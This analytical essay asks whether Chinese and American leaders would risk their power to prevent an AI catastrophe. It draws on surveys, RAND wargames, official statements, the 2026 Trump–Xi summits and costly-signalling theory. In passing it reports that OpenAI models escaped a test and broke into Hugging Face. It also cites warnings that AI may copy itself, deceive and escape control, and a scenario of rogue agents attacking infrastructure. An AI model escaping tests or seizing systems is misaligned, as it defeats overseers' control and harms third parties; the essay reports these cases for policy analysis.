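Political leaders rarely take part in experiments, so researchers need to know whether results from the public also apply to leaders. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer (2022) collected experiments run on both ordinary people and political elites, such as legislators, officials and military officers. He compared how much 162 experimental changes, such as a new wording, affected each group. After correcting for the number of comparisons, he found a significant difference between the groups in only 19.

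Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found a weakness in this reassuring result. Two groups will look alike if an experiment affects neither of them. After they removed unsuitable cases and combined similar ones, only 28 of the changes significantly affected the public and only 30 significantly affected elites. In 19 of those 30, the public reacted significantly differently from elites. This probably exaggerates the gap, because choosing cases with large effects on elites also picks out those where elites reacted strongly by chance. Still, it would be unwise to assume that leaders react as students do.

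These politicians differ even more from dictators. Nearly all of them were legislators in democracies, who share power with many colleagues and can expect to retire safely. A dictator who seized power in a coup took a much bigger gamble than standing for parliament. But one who then kept power for twenty years may have done so by being careful, so we can't be sure whether dictators would take more or fewer risks than the politicians in the experiments.

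### Opinion in China and the United States

Surveys can at least reach people who may one day run an authoritarian state. In April 2024, Corvino and Li asked 1,028 students about AI for *Survey* (2024), an article published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. The students were at China's two leading universities, Peking and Tsinghua, and Xi Jinping studied at Tsinghua.

Some 35% of the students said they would support a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43% said they would not. Americans had been much more favourable a year earlier. A YouGov poll found 58–61% in favour, depending on the wording, and 19–23% against, while the research group Rethink Priorities estimated 51% in favour and 25% against. The comparison is rough because the students were an elite group rather than a sample of all adults, and because the American polls came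 soon after a widely reported open letter calling for a pause.

The students probably opposed a pause mainly because they saw little danger. Only 17% thought AI could threaten the human race, and 80% expected it to do more good than harm. They ranked AI below nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters as a likely cause of human extinction. The pause would have been worldwide, so they weren't being asked to let the United States get ahead, although some may have doubted that the Americans would keep to it.

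But about 85% of these respondents wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Corvino and Li also cite a survey by a Beijing research group in which 91% of Chinese respondents wanted a mandatory framework for ethics and safety, but only about a third wanted any pause in building large models.

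Censorship makes some of these answers hard to trust. The students were anonymous but had to give their ID on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, to get paid, and their answers on regulation and cooperation match what their government says it wants. But when they ranked the dangers of AI, the most common first choice was surveillance or loss of privacy (27%), which would be surprising if they were simply repeating the official line.

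American polls suggest that voters want both safety and an advantage over China. In 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute found that 59% supported an agreement between the two countries to ban AI in drone warfare. In another of its polls, 71% disapproved of the chip designer Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred speed. But it is easier to choose rules over speed than to let a rival win in order to reduce the risk of extinction.

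Leaders might not recognize even strong public support for an agreement. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) compared surveys from 2004 to 2024 of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. A president with the same misconception might overestimate how many votes they would lose by signing an international agreement.

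None of these surveys asked what chance of losing power somebody would accept to prevent a catastrophe. Researchers could ask people close to power, at least in the United States, where the political scientist Anton Peez recruited 253 executive branch staff for an experiment on the Russian invasion of Ukraine. The answers would be useful, but officials might be reluctant to admit, even anonymously, that they would risk everyone's life to keep their jobs. Chinese officials would also run the risk that someone would treat the question itself as disloyal.

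### Simulated crises

Players in a simulation have to argue with each other and settle on a course of action, as a real government would. The most relevant simulations are the "Day After AGI" exercises published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. The players act as the president's most senior security advisers and recommend what he should do.

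*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. The players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have already reached it and asks the government for help.

Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back Chinese work. Those who stressed the danger to humanity recommended steps that could sacrifice some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. So some experienced people were willing, at least in a game, to give up part of a lead for safety. RAND doesn't report in its key takeaways how many players took this view, or whether any group as a whole recommended it to the president.

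The one-leader model would predict this split, but the split doesn't prove that fear of AI changed anyone's mind. People who already favoured cooperation with China may also have been more willing to stress the danger. Players also wanted a more aggressive response if they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report, describes four runs in which the catastrophe has already begun. A huge cyberattack takes over vehicles, robots and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

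The players' preferred response to China depended almost entirely on who they thought was to blame for the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was AI agents, they thought the United States would have to cooperate quickly with China to lock down computer networks. The United States could not do both, and in a real crisis, a government that guessed wrong in the first week might make later cooperation impossible.

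The players' willingness to cooperate is encouraging, but the scenario made cooperation unusually easy. The organisers told them that AI was definitely responsible, and people had already died. A leader deciding on a moratorium would have to act on a forecast, against the advice of people who thought the forecast was wrong. A joint emergency lockdown of networks would also threaten a government much less than years of foreign inspections.

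About 50 people took part in these four runs, including 17 current or former officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each exercise lasted two hours and required no preparation. More importantly, everyone played an adviser, so nobody played the Chinese leadership or a president who might lose the next election. Cooperation required players to give up a national advantage, but never their own power.

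RAND continued the series with *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which covers ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI starts a pandemic. Like the cyberattack scenario, it mainly tests how a government would respond to a disaster, and only indirectly what it would give up to prevent one. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations in all. If the centre kept consistent records of what the players recommended, it could count how often they chose to give up a lead and check whether former officials did so less often than analysts.

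Governments outside the United States have tried similar exercises. In spring 2025 the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise with a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). Based on the exercise, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, but this advice isn't evidence of what a Canadian leader would sacrifice.

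Other games let players compete directly. In Intelligence Rising, which dates from 2018, teams representing countries and companies develop AI over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the experience of three senior facilitators who had overseen 43 games. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, but there were also recurring doubts about whether these would hold. The agreements are some evidence that rivals will not always race. But the game is partly meant to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, so the players had more encouragement to take the danger seriously than most governments get. The evidence is also mostly what the facilitators noticed and remembered, rather than a controlled comparison of teams.

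Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and several colleagues ran about 25 tabletop games while preparing *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast. The story has two endings: one where the United States keeps racing and AI kills nearly everyone, and one where the country slows down in time to keep control. The endings reflect what the writers found plausible, so they don't show how often players in the games chose to slow down.

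A Westerner who plays a dictator in a simulated crisis has to guess how much a real one would fear his own generals. Organisers could make that fear part of the game by having other players act as generals who can remove the leader, and by paying the person playing the leader only if he avoids both a coup and a catastrophe. Former officials from authoritarian governments would probably play the leader more realistically than Western analysts, since some of them have seen what happens to people who lose power struggles.

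## What governments have said and done about AI

China and the United States have both acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. Their leaders met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time, but by early December neither government had accepted a limit on it that put its own hold on power at risk. Official statements give some idea of how seriously a government takes the danger, but they are easy to make, so what governments have done about companies, chips and inspections is better evidence of what they would give up.

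### China's warnings

The Chinese government has written about losing control of AI since September 2024, when it published an AI safety framework under the guidance of its internet regulator. According to NDTV's *Explained*, which carries a Reuters report, the framework did not rule out that future AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. A year later, the regulator added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was about threats to human survival. The 2026 edition adds that AI is becoming more capable of deception, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

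These frameworks are guidance rather than law, and they list loss of control as one risk among many. Xi Jinping's statement to an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 carries more weight. He said that AI should "always remain under human control". In the same speech he objected to countries that define national security too broadly, a complaint about American limits on chip exports.

The Party's press has been more explicit than Xi. In January 2026 the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") by Peng and Zeng (2026). Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soon afterwards the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, published a commentary by Zhong (2026),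 *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). It compared the models to a student who leaves an exam to search the teacher's drawers for the answers, and reported a growing view that loss of control is a real risk. But it blamed the American government for leaving safety to the market, and said that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer.

The strongest statement came on 16 November, three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, when an article in *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

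It is less clear whose view the article represents. *Qiushi* publishes speeches by Xi, but also articles by officials, scholars and its own staff, who can explore an idea without committing the leadership to it. As jacquesthibs notes, some may read the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the article did not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also take the key phrase, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, which sounds less like AI that rapidly improves itself.

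At the least, the article shows that editors at a Party journal thought they could safely print a warning about human survival in the week of a summit, so they probably didn't expect the leadership to object. This is a reason to think that senior Chinese officials put p, the chance of catastrophe in the one-leader model, above zero. It doesn't indicate whether they put it at 0.1% or 10%, and the model gives very different answers for the two.

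### Why Beijing rejects a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down and let independent monitors work inside them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea of a slower pace. The Chinese response was hostile. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes an editorial in China Daily, a state newspaper, that called the proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared them to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The Global Times, a nationalist tabloid, called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering.

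Part of this was propaganda, but the suspicion had some basis. The United States was ahead and already restricting China's access to the best chips. If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would stay ahead.

Suppose a Chinese leader has an exit value of 0.40, the earlier estimate for a dictator facing a coup, and sees a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe. He would accept about an 8% chance of losing power to remove that danger. If he also saw a 20% chance that an American victory would force him from power, he would accept about a 27% chance of losing power for an agreement that removed both dangers. A slowdown that left the Americans ahead would remove only the danger of catastrophe, and he might think it increased the danger from an American victory.

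So hostility to a plan by three American companies doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a treaty that bound both governments and gave China a veto. China has shown some interest in international rules that it helps to write. In 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, with headquarters in Shanghai.

Mint reports that some engineers in Chinese laboratories see an AI apocalypse as a remote, first-world problem because their models still trail American ones by months or more. Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently.

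Under a policy called "AI Plus", the Chinese government wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, as Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026) ("Communists and AI") reports. A country could put existing AI into every factory and hospital without building superintelligence, so the policy doesn't conflict directly with a moratorium. Chinese companies' work on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, conflicts with a moratorium much more. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that the chief AI scientist at the large company Tencent calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese companies were openly working on this part of an intelligence explosion while *Qiushi* was warning about one.

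China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies. It relies on legal duties for developers, state standards, security assessments and outside testing. These measures give the state plenty of information about companies, but an independent monitor might also discover how the state uses their products. Nobody has offered China a reciprocal system of monitors, so its silence does not mean it would refuse to admit inspectors under a treaty.

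### What "political security" means

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026) ("China's double fear of artificial intelligence"), which draws on Newsweek, reports that Chen put regime security first among six risks. He worried that hostile forces could use foreign AI models to spread messages that would threaten China's "political security". Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, instead describes the first risk as damage to social stability from deepfakes and influence operations. She adds that the essay doesn't mention human extinction.

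Both descriptions are fair, because the Party deliberately treats the people's security and its own as inseparable. In its doctrine, the security of the people is the purpose of national security, and political security is the foundation. The core of political security is the survival of the Party's rule. If the people can't be safe without the Party, anything that weakens the Party endangers them. Threats could therefore include both a fake video that starts a panic and an accurate report that embarrasses a minister.

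An AI takeover would endanger both the Party and the people, so the distinction between their safety matters mainly when a protective measure threatens the Party. American inspectors in Chinese data centres might make the population safer, but Chen's ministry could reasonably describe them as a danger to political security. "Human control" is ambiguous for the same reason, since officials can sincerely support it and mean control by the Party.

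Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, has said that Musk told him about warning officials during a visit to China that any superintelligence built there would run the country instead of the Party. The officials took this badly, according to Tegmark, and China brought in its first rules on generative AI soon afterwards.

Musk did visit Beijing at the end of May 2023, and said a few days later that he had discussed the risks of AI with senior officials and expected China to regulate it. But the account of the officials' reaction is second-hand, and Tegmark, who campaigns against superintelligence, has an interest in the story being true. The only evidence that Musk's warning had any effect is that China issued the rules after his visit, in July 2023, but it had published a draft in April, several weeks before he arrived. The rules are also mostly about a different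 danger. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state, but they don't address an AI that escapes control.

The argument would be good even if no official had ever heard it, but we can't tell from the story whether China's rulers have accepted it.

### What the Party gains from AI

Even so, AI has been useful to the Party. The best evidence is *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They matched records of protests in China during the 2010s with records of government purchases, and found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest.

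Police buy more technology where they expect trouble, so counting protests afterwards wouldn't show whether the purchases worked. Researchers used the weather instead, because people are more likely to protest on a fine day and police can't affect the weather. In places that had bought more facial recognition, good weather was followed by a smaller increase in unrest, which suggests that the cameras discouraged people from protesting. The companies that won the contracts also went on to produce more new software, for private customers as well as the government.

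These results are about an earlier kind of AI, and how much it contributed is open to question. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance depends above all on a huge organisation of police officers and informants, much of which is older than the technology. If Pei is right, the Party could manage without the newest AI. The MIRI researchers' draft treaty also allows the continued use of existing models, so signing it wouldn't require the Party to take down any cameras. But the Party would give up the prospect of much more powerful tools, such as systems that could replace the informants.

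Officials seldom discuss AI surveillance in public. Introvigne (2026), in *“Magnifica Humanitas” and Xi Jinping’s Thought on AI*, compares a papal encyclical that warned against surveillance with a long essay on AI in the newspaper of the Central Party School. The essay did not mention surveillance. Introvigne is a harsh critic of the Chinese Communist Party, and the omission could have several explanations, but a government that relied on surveillance tools would have little reason to draw attention to them.

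AI could also make the Party less secure. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in China that AI might eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years and shake society to its foundations, according to Vedomosti. Mass unemployment would weaken a government that justifies its rule partly by rising living standards. A leader worried about this might welcome slower AI development, as long as his rivals slowed down too.

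The Chinese Communist Party has given up growth before to keep control. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, was about to raise at least $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. The authorities stopped the sale two days before trading was due to start, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping had made the decision himself. Regulators later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and made Ant reorganise its business. The wider campaign against technology companies helped cut their market value by more than $1 trillion.

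The regulators also had an ordinary reason to act. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so other lenders would have suffered most of the losses if borrowers had stopped paying.

The Ant case makes it more plausible that the Party would stop an AI company that seemed to threaten its rule. It doesn't suggest that the Party would accept a measure that weakened its rule, because the campaign hurt investors and entrepreneurs but increased Xi's power. The Party also didn't have to worry about a race with the United States. When China's economy slowed, the government relaxed the campaign, and in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's models had impressed people around the world, Xi invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders.

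China may be making a similar choice about chips. The United States allows it to buy the H200, a fairly advanced Nvidia chip, under licence. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, says Chinese companies have ordered few because China is trying to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If so, Beijing is accepting slower progress now for the sake of independence from a rival rather than for safety.

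### The United States and its lead

Trump has shown less concern about losing control of AI than the Chinese press has. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked an order by President Biden that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. He dismissed claims that AI could take over the world, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He has sounded less certain at other times, and once said of superintelligence that "it may be too super".

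His administration calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. When American officials announce an agreement about SI, they mean AI in general, including today's chatbots.

On 26 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he justified this by saying that the United States was ahead of China by at least a year, and perhaps a year and a half or more. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added.

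A few days later, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord in which the companies promised stronger internal controls. At a follow-up meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines. By the end of December, the companies were to hire outside auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls that would keep models from getting into systems in unexpected ways. Sputnik quotes the White House statement that they would have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. Auditors could be useful if they are competent and the companies listen to them. But the accord doesn't limit what the companies may build, and they bear nearly all of the burden, so it is little evidence of what Trump would give up.

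Trump's tone changed somewhat in November. On the 19th he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The next day he announced at a press conference that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and also said that "whoever wins SI wins". According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he also told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

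An American president might refuse to limit AI because he fears losing an election or because he fears losing the lead in AI. Trump's case suggests the second reason. The Constitution bars him from running for president again, and polls such as Gallup's suggest that moderate limits would be popular. He had not slowed AI down before the 3 November elections, in which his party lost both chambers of Congress, although there is no sign that AI decided the result. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, is already calling for a ban on superintelligence, so she evidently doesn't expect the position to ruin her politically.

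The president also had some political cover from the industry, because the heads of three leading AI companies had asked for a slower pace. He can hardly claim that all his wealthy supporters would desert him for agreeing. Other investors might, since share prices depend heavily on AI, and his remark about trillions of dollars suggests that he has them in mind.

In the one-leader model, a president who has to leave office in two years anyway should be easy to persuade. If leaving early were worth 0.9 to him, he would accept up to a 10% chance of losing office to remove a 1% danger. Fear of losing office therefore doesn't easily explain Trump's refusal, unless he thinks the danger is well below 1% or doubts that an agreement would remove it.

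The lead doesn't fully explain Trump's refusal either. He thinks it is at least twice the six months that the MIRI researchers estimated, so by his own estimate he could pause for six months and still be ahead. He has also treated parts of the lead as negotiable. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, he put off tougher limits on chip exports around the time of the Shenzhen summit. "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there," he said. He has suggested that China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best.

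A leader who will give up a little of the lead in AI for a smoother summit, but not for protection from AI, probably doesn't think he needs much protection. This would also explain why he doesn't behave like the frontrunner in Roussel and colleagues' model, who should be easier to persuade to pause than the laggard. That result assumes a 15% chance that racing ends in a loss of control. A frontrunner who thinks the chance is close to zero has no reason to pause. But we can't be sure how much of the leader's refusal comes from his beliefs and how much from what he wants.

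His officials are firmer than he is about keeping the American lead over China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The new rules will lose American companies some sales. Of the American government's actions on AI in the autumn of 2026, this one came closest to being costly, and its purpose was to stay ahead of China.

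### Russia

There is much less evidence about Russia, which is well behind both countries in AI. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He also said that AI brings threats that are hard to predict, and that nobody should have a monopoly on it. In 2023 he called a Western monopoly in AI unacceptable. In these remarks he was concerned with who controls AI, and said little about whether anyone can control it.

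Russia has opposed even mild international steps on military AI. In December 2023 it was one of four countries to vote against a United Nations resolution that expressed concern about autonomous weapons and asked for a report on them. A year later it was one of three, with Belarus and North Korea, to vote against a follow-up. Its army was using drones on a large scale in Ukraine, so it had a reason to avoid limits on autonomous weapons.

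Putin met Trump and Xi together in Shenzhen in November 2026, but the statements on AI came from the separate meeting between Trump and Xi. A government that is far behind in AI might gain more than anyone from a halt that bound the countries ahead of it, but nothing in the Russian record suggests that Putin sees it that way.

### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The table lists what they agreed about AI and how each agreement might hurt a leader politically.

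| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Likely political price |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | They discussed guardrails but signed nothing | None |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Possible embarrassment after an incident |
| Shenzhen, November | A spoken understanding that humans should take part in military decisions, and a general aim of keeping AI under human control | Very small, since neither side can check |

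The May meeting produced little, and Stan (2026) titled a preview of the September one *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The September summit produced more. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said that the two countries had set up a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Xi had urged Trump to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs.

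An incident channel could save lives if an AI system escaped in one country and began to spread to the other. To use it, a government would have to admit that it had lost control of something, which neither would want to do. Each government also decides what to report, and it can report only what its own officials are willing to pass on. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that the two countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing these methods might reveal some technical secrets, but it wouldn't bring foreign inspectors into either country's data centres.

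The governments gave different accounts of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. In the account by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide over life and death") points out that nobody has explained how much involvement would be enough. It could mean that a commander approves a whole operation in advance, or that he has to confirm every strike.

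Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the new understanding extends that idea to other military operations. The promise is also easy for a ruler to make, because letting machines start wars would give away some of his own power. A dictator in particular would want soldiers to wait for his orders. Since the promise serves both safety and the leaders' own power, we can't tell from it which matters more to either man.

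The three meetings produced no terms comparable to those in the MIRI researchers' draft. Neither country agreed to limit its computing power, declare its chips or admit inspectors. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition, and that the United States "must stay ahead".

Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She thought the Chinese government no longer knew whom to talk to in Washington, where Trump's cabinet was arguing over chip exports. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, expected the relationship between the two countries to become more "tit-for-tat" once the new Congress met in January 2027.

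Trump has said that Xi will attend the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami on 14–15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). CNA reports that Trump had told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem while both were in charge. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so Xi would have to consider whether the next president would keep any promise made in Miami.

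## Actions that would reveal a government's priorities

The leaders of China and the United States have both endorsed human control of AI, and they gave up almost nothing by doing so. A *willing* leadership here means one that would accept a serious risk of losing power to prevent an AI catastrophe. An *unwilling* one would not, either because it doesn't believe in the danger or because it values power more. To learn whether a leadership is willing, we need to see it do something that most unwilling leaderships would avoid.

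### Why a sacrifice reveals more than a speech

Political scientists use the idea of costly signals to explain how governments convince each other of things they might lie about. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. A leader can *tie his hands* by making a public commitment that people at home will punish him for breaking, or he can *sink costs* by spending in advance, for example on mobilising troops. Kydd (2000) applied the idea to trust and found that trustworthy governments can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

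An action can show that leaders would risk losing power to prevent an AI catastrophe only if they expect it to put their power at risk. Gorbachev's concessions, which Kydd discussed, helped to persuade Western governments that the Soviet Union would not take advantage of the West, but Gorbachev probably didn't expect to lose office as a result. A government that spent $100 billion on AI safety research would show that it took the danger seriously, but we still wouldn't know whether its leader would risk a coup.

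How much we should learn from an act depends on how much more likely a willing government is to do it than an unwilling one. Suppose we start with even odds that a government is willing. The percentages in this table are invented for illustration.

| Act | Willing governments that would do it | Unwilling governments that would do it | Odds of willingness if it does | Odds if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
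| Gives a speech about the dangers of AI | 90% | 80% | 1.125 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Admits foreign inspectors | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

Giving the speech barely changes the odds that a government is willing to risk losing power, because nearly every government would give it. Admitting inspectors raises the chance from 50% to 75%. On these numbers, refusing to give the speech is as strong evidence against willingness as refusing inspectors, because few willing governments would refuse to give it.

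Even a politically risky act won't fully convince a sceptic. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% chance, would move only to 1 to 3, or 25%. A second act would raise the odds further, but not by much if the same hidden motive could explain both.

Only 60% of the willing governments in the example admit inspectors, because doing so is dangerous for them too. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) gives this danger as one of the main reasons governments find it harder to prove good intentions than to prove that they will fight. A government that buys tanks to prove it will fight gets some use out of them, while a government that disarms to prove it is peaceful becomes more vulnerable to every country, not only the one it wants to reassure.

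### Sacrifices that a deceiver would also make

A government may make large sacrifices to fake good intentions if it stands to gain enough. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that making sacrifices up front ("sinking costs") would do little to reassure rivals, because an aggressive government gains even more than a restrained one if its rivals leave it alone until it has won. An aggressive government would therefore make the same sacrifices and break its word later.

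A ruler who hoped for permanent power could reason in the same way. He might accept embarrassing inspections of his known data centres, and even a small risk of a coup, if this kept his rivals quiet while a hidden project continued.

A different weakness of public promises is that people at home may not care whether a leader keeps his word to a foreign rival. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for breaking threats, or did not punish broken assurances at all. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment which found that public punishment could make assurances credible, but they doubt the punishment would outweigh the gains from overwhelming power.

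They see more promise in having a government deposit money or other assets with a neutral party and forfeit them if it breaks the agreement. This would cost an honest government little and a dishonest one a lot, though perhaps no deposit could be large enough to match the value of winning the AI race.

Intentions can also change after a government has signalled them. A president may leave office, or a ruler who sincerely accepted limits may change his mind once victory looks close. An act the leader has to repeat, such as letting inspectors in every month, gives fresh evidence each time.

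### What different acts would show

**Admitting foreign inspectors to data centres** could seriously weaken a leader's hold on power. His opponents could call him a traitor, and the inspectors might learn things that would help someone overthrow him. He might also agree for other reasons, such as to send his own inspectors into a rival's data centres. He could fake openness by showing inspectors only the sites he had declared. Patell and Guest point out that ruling out secret data centres might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country, which is more invasive than visiting known buildings. Short-notice inspections of sites his security services use would therefore be better evidence of his priorities than a tour of a commercial data centre.

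**Declaring computing capacity** is less politically risky. The army may object to giving the enemy a list of targets, but few citizens will notice. A government can easily leave things out, although *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that other countries can check part of a declaration with satellites and spies, for instance by looking at power supplies. A leader might also declare the country's chips to impress investors or frighten a rival. Those motives would be less likely to explain a declaration that exposed an embarrassing weakness.

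The political risk of **halting a country's leading AI developer** depends on who controls the company. An American president would anger investors and perhaps donors, while a dictator might welcome an excuse to break a tycoon who had grown too powerful. The Chinese government's campaign against Jack Ma shows that stopping a company can strengthen a ruler. A leader could also fake a halt by moving the engineers and chips to a military laboratory. Stopping a project that belonged to his own security service would be more revealing, because he would be giving up a tool he uses to rule.

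**Accepting limits while ahead** means giving up a prize that may be within reach, and critics at home would call it surrender. But the leader could cheat in secret, or agree to a ceiling too high to affect him. He might also want to freeze the race while he was winning it. Chinese newspapers suspected this motive in the American companies that called for a slowdown. Yoder argues that arms limits are convincing only if they favour the other side, since an insincere government would also sign limits that favoured itself. A ceiling that stopped the leading country but let the other one catch up would meet this condition.

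**Sharing news of an AI accident** would damage a government that claims to have everything under control. But the government could share minor accidents and hide serious ones. It might report an accident because the news was about to leak, because it wanted to blame a company it disliked, or because it hoped to scare a rival into slowing down. The report would be most convincing as a sign of the government's priorities if it came before outsiders had noticed anything and if it implicated people close to the leader. The Soviet announcement about Chernobyl failed at least the first test, because Swedish instruments had already detected the fallout.

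Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue that a leader's choices at home can shape his reputation abroad, perhaps as much as his foreign policy. When Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986, some American sceptics noticed. A ruler who let engineers publish evidence that an AI system had escaped control, and didn't punish them, would give up some control over information without exposing his country's defences. A ruler who cared about safety but distrusted foreigners might therefore find this easier than admitting inspectors.

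### Who is ahead

A state that is behind in the race gains from a pause whatever its priorities, because a pause stops its rival from getting further ahead. Suppose that, when behind, 90% of governments willing to risk losing power to prevent a catastrophe would accept a pause, and 75% of unwilling ones would too. If the odds that a government was willing started out even, its acceptance would raise them only to 1.2 to 1. If 50% of willing governments and 10% of unwilling ones would accept a pause when ahead, acceptance would raise the odds to 5 to 1. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why signing a pause agreement would be better evidence of willingness from Washington than from Beijing as long as the United States leads.

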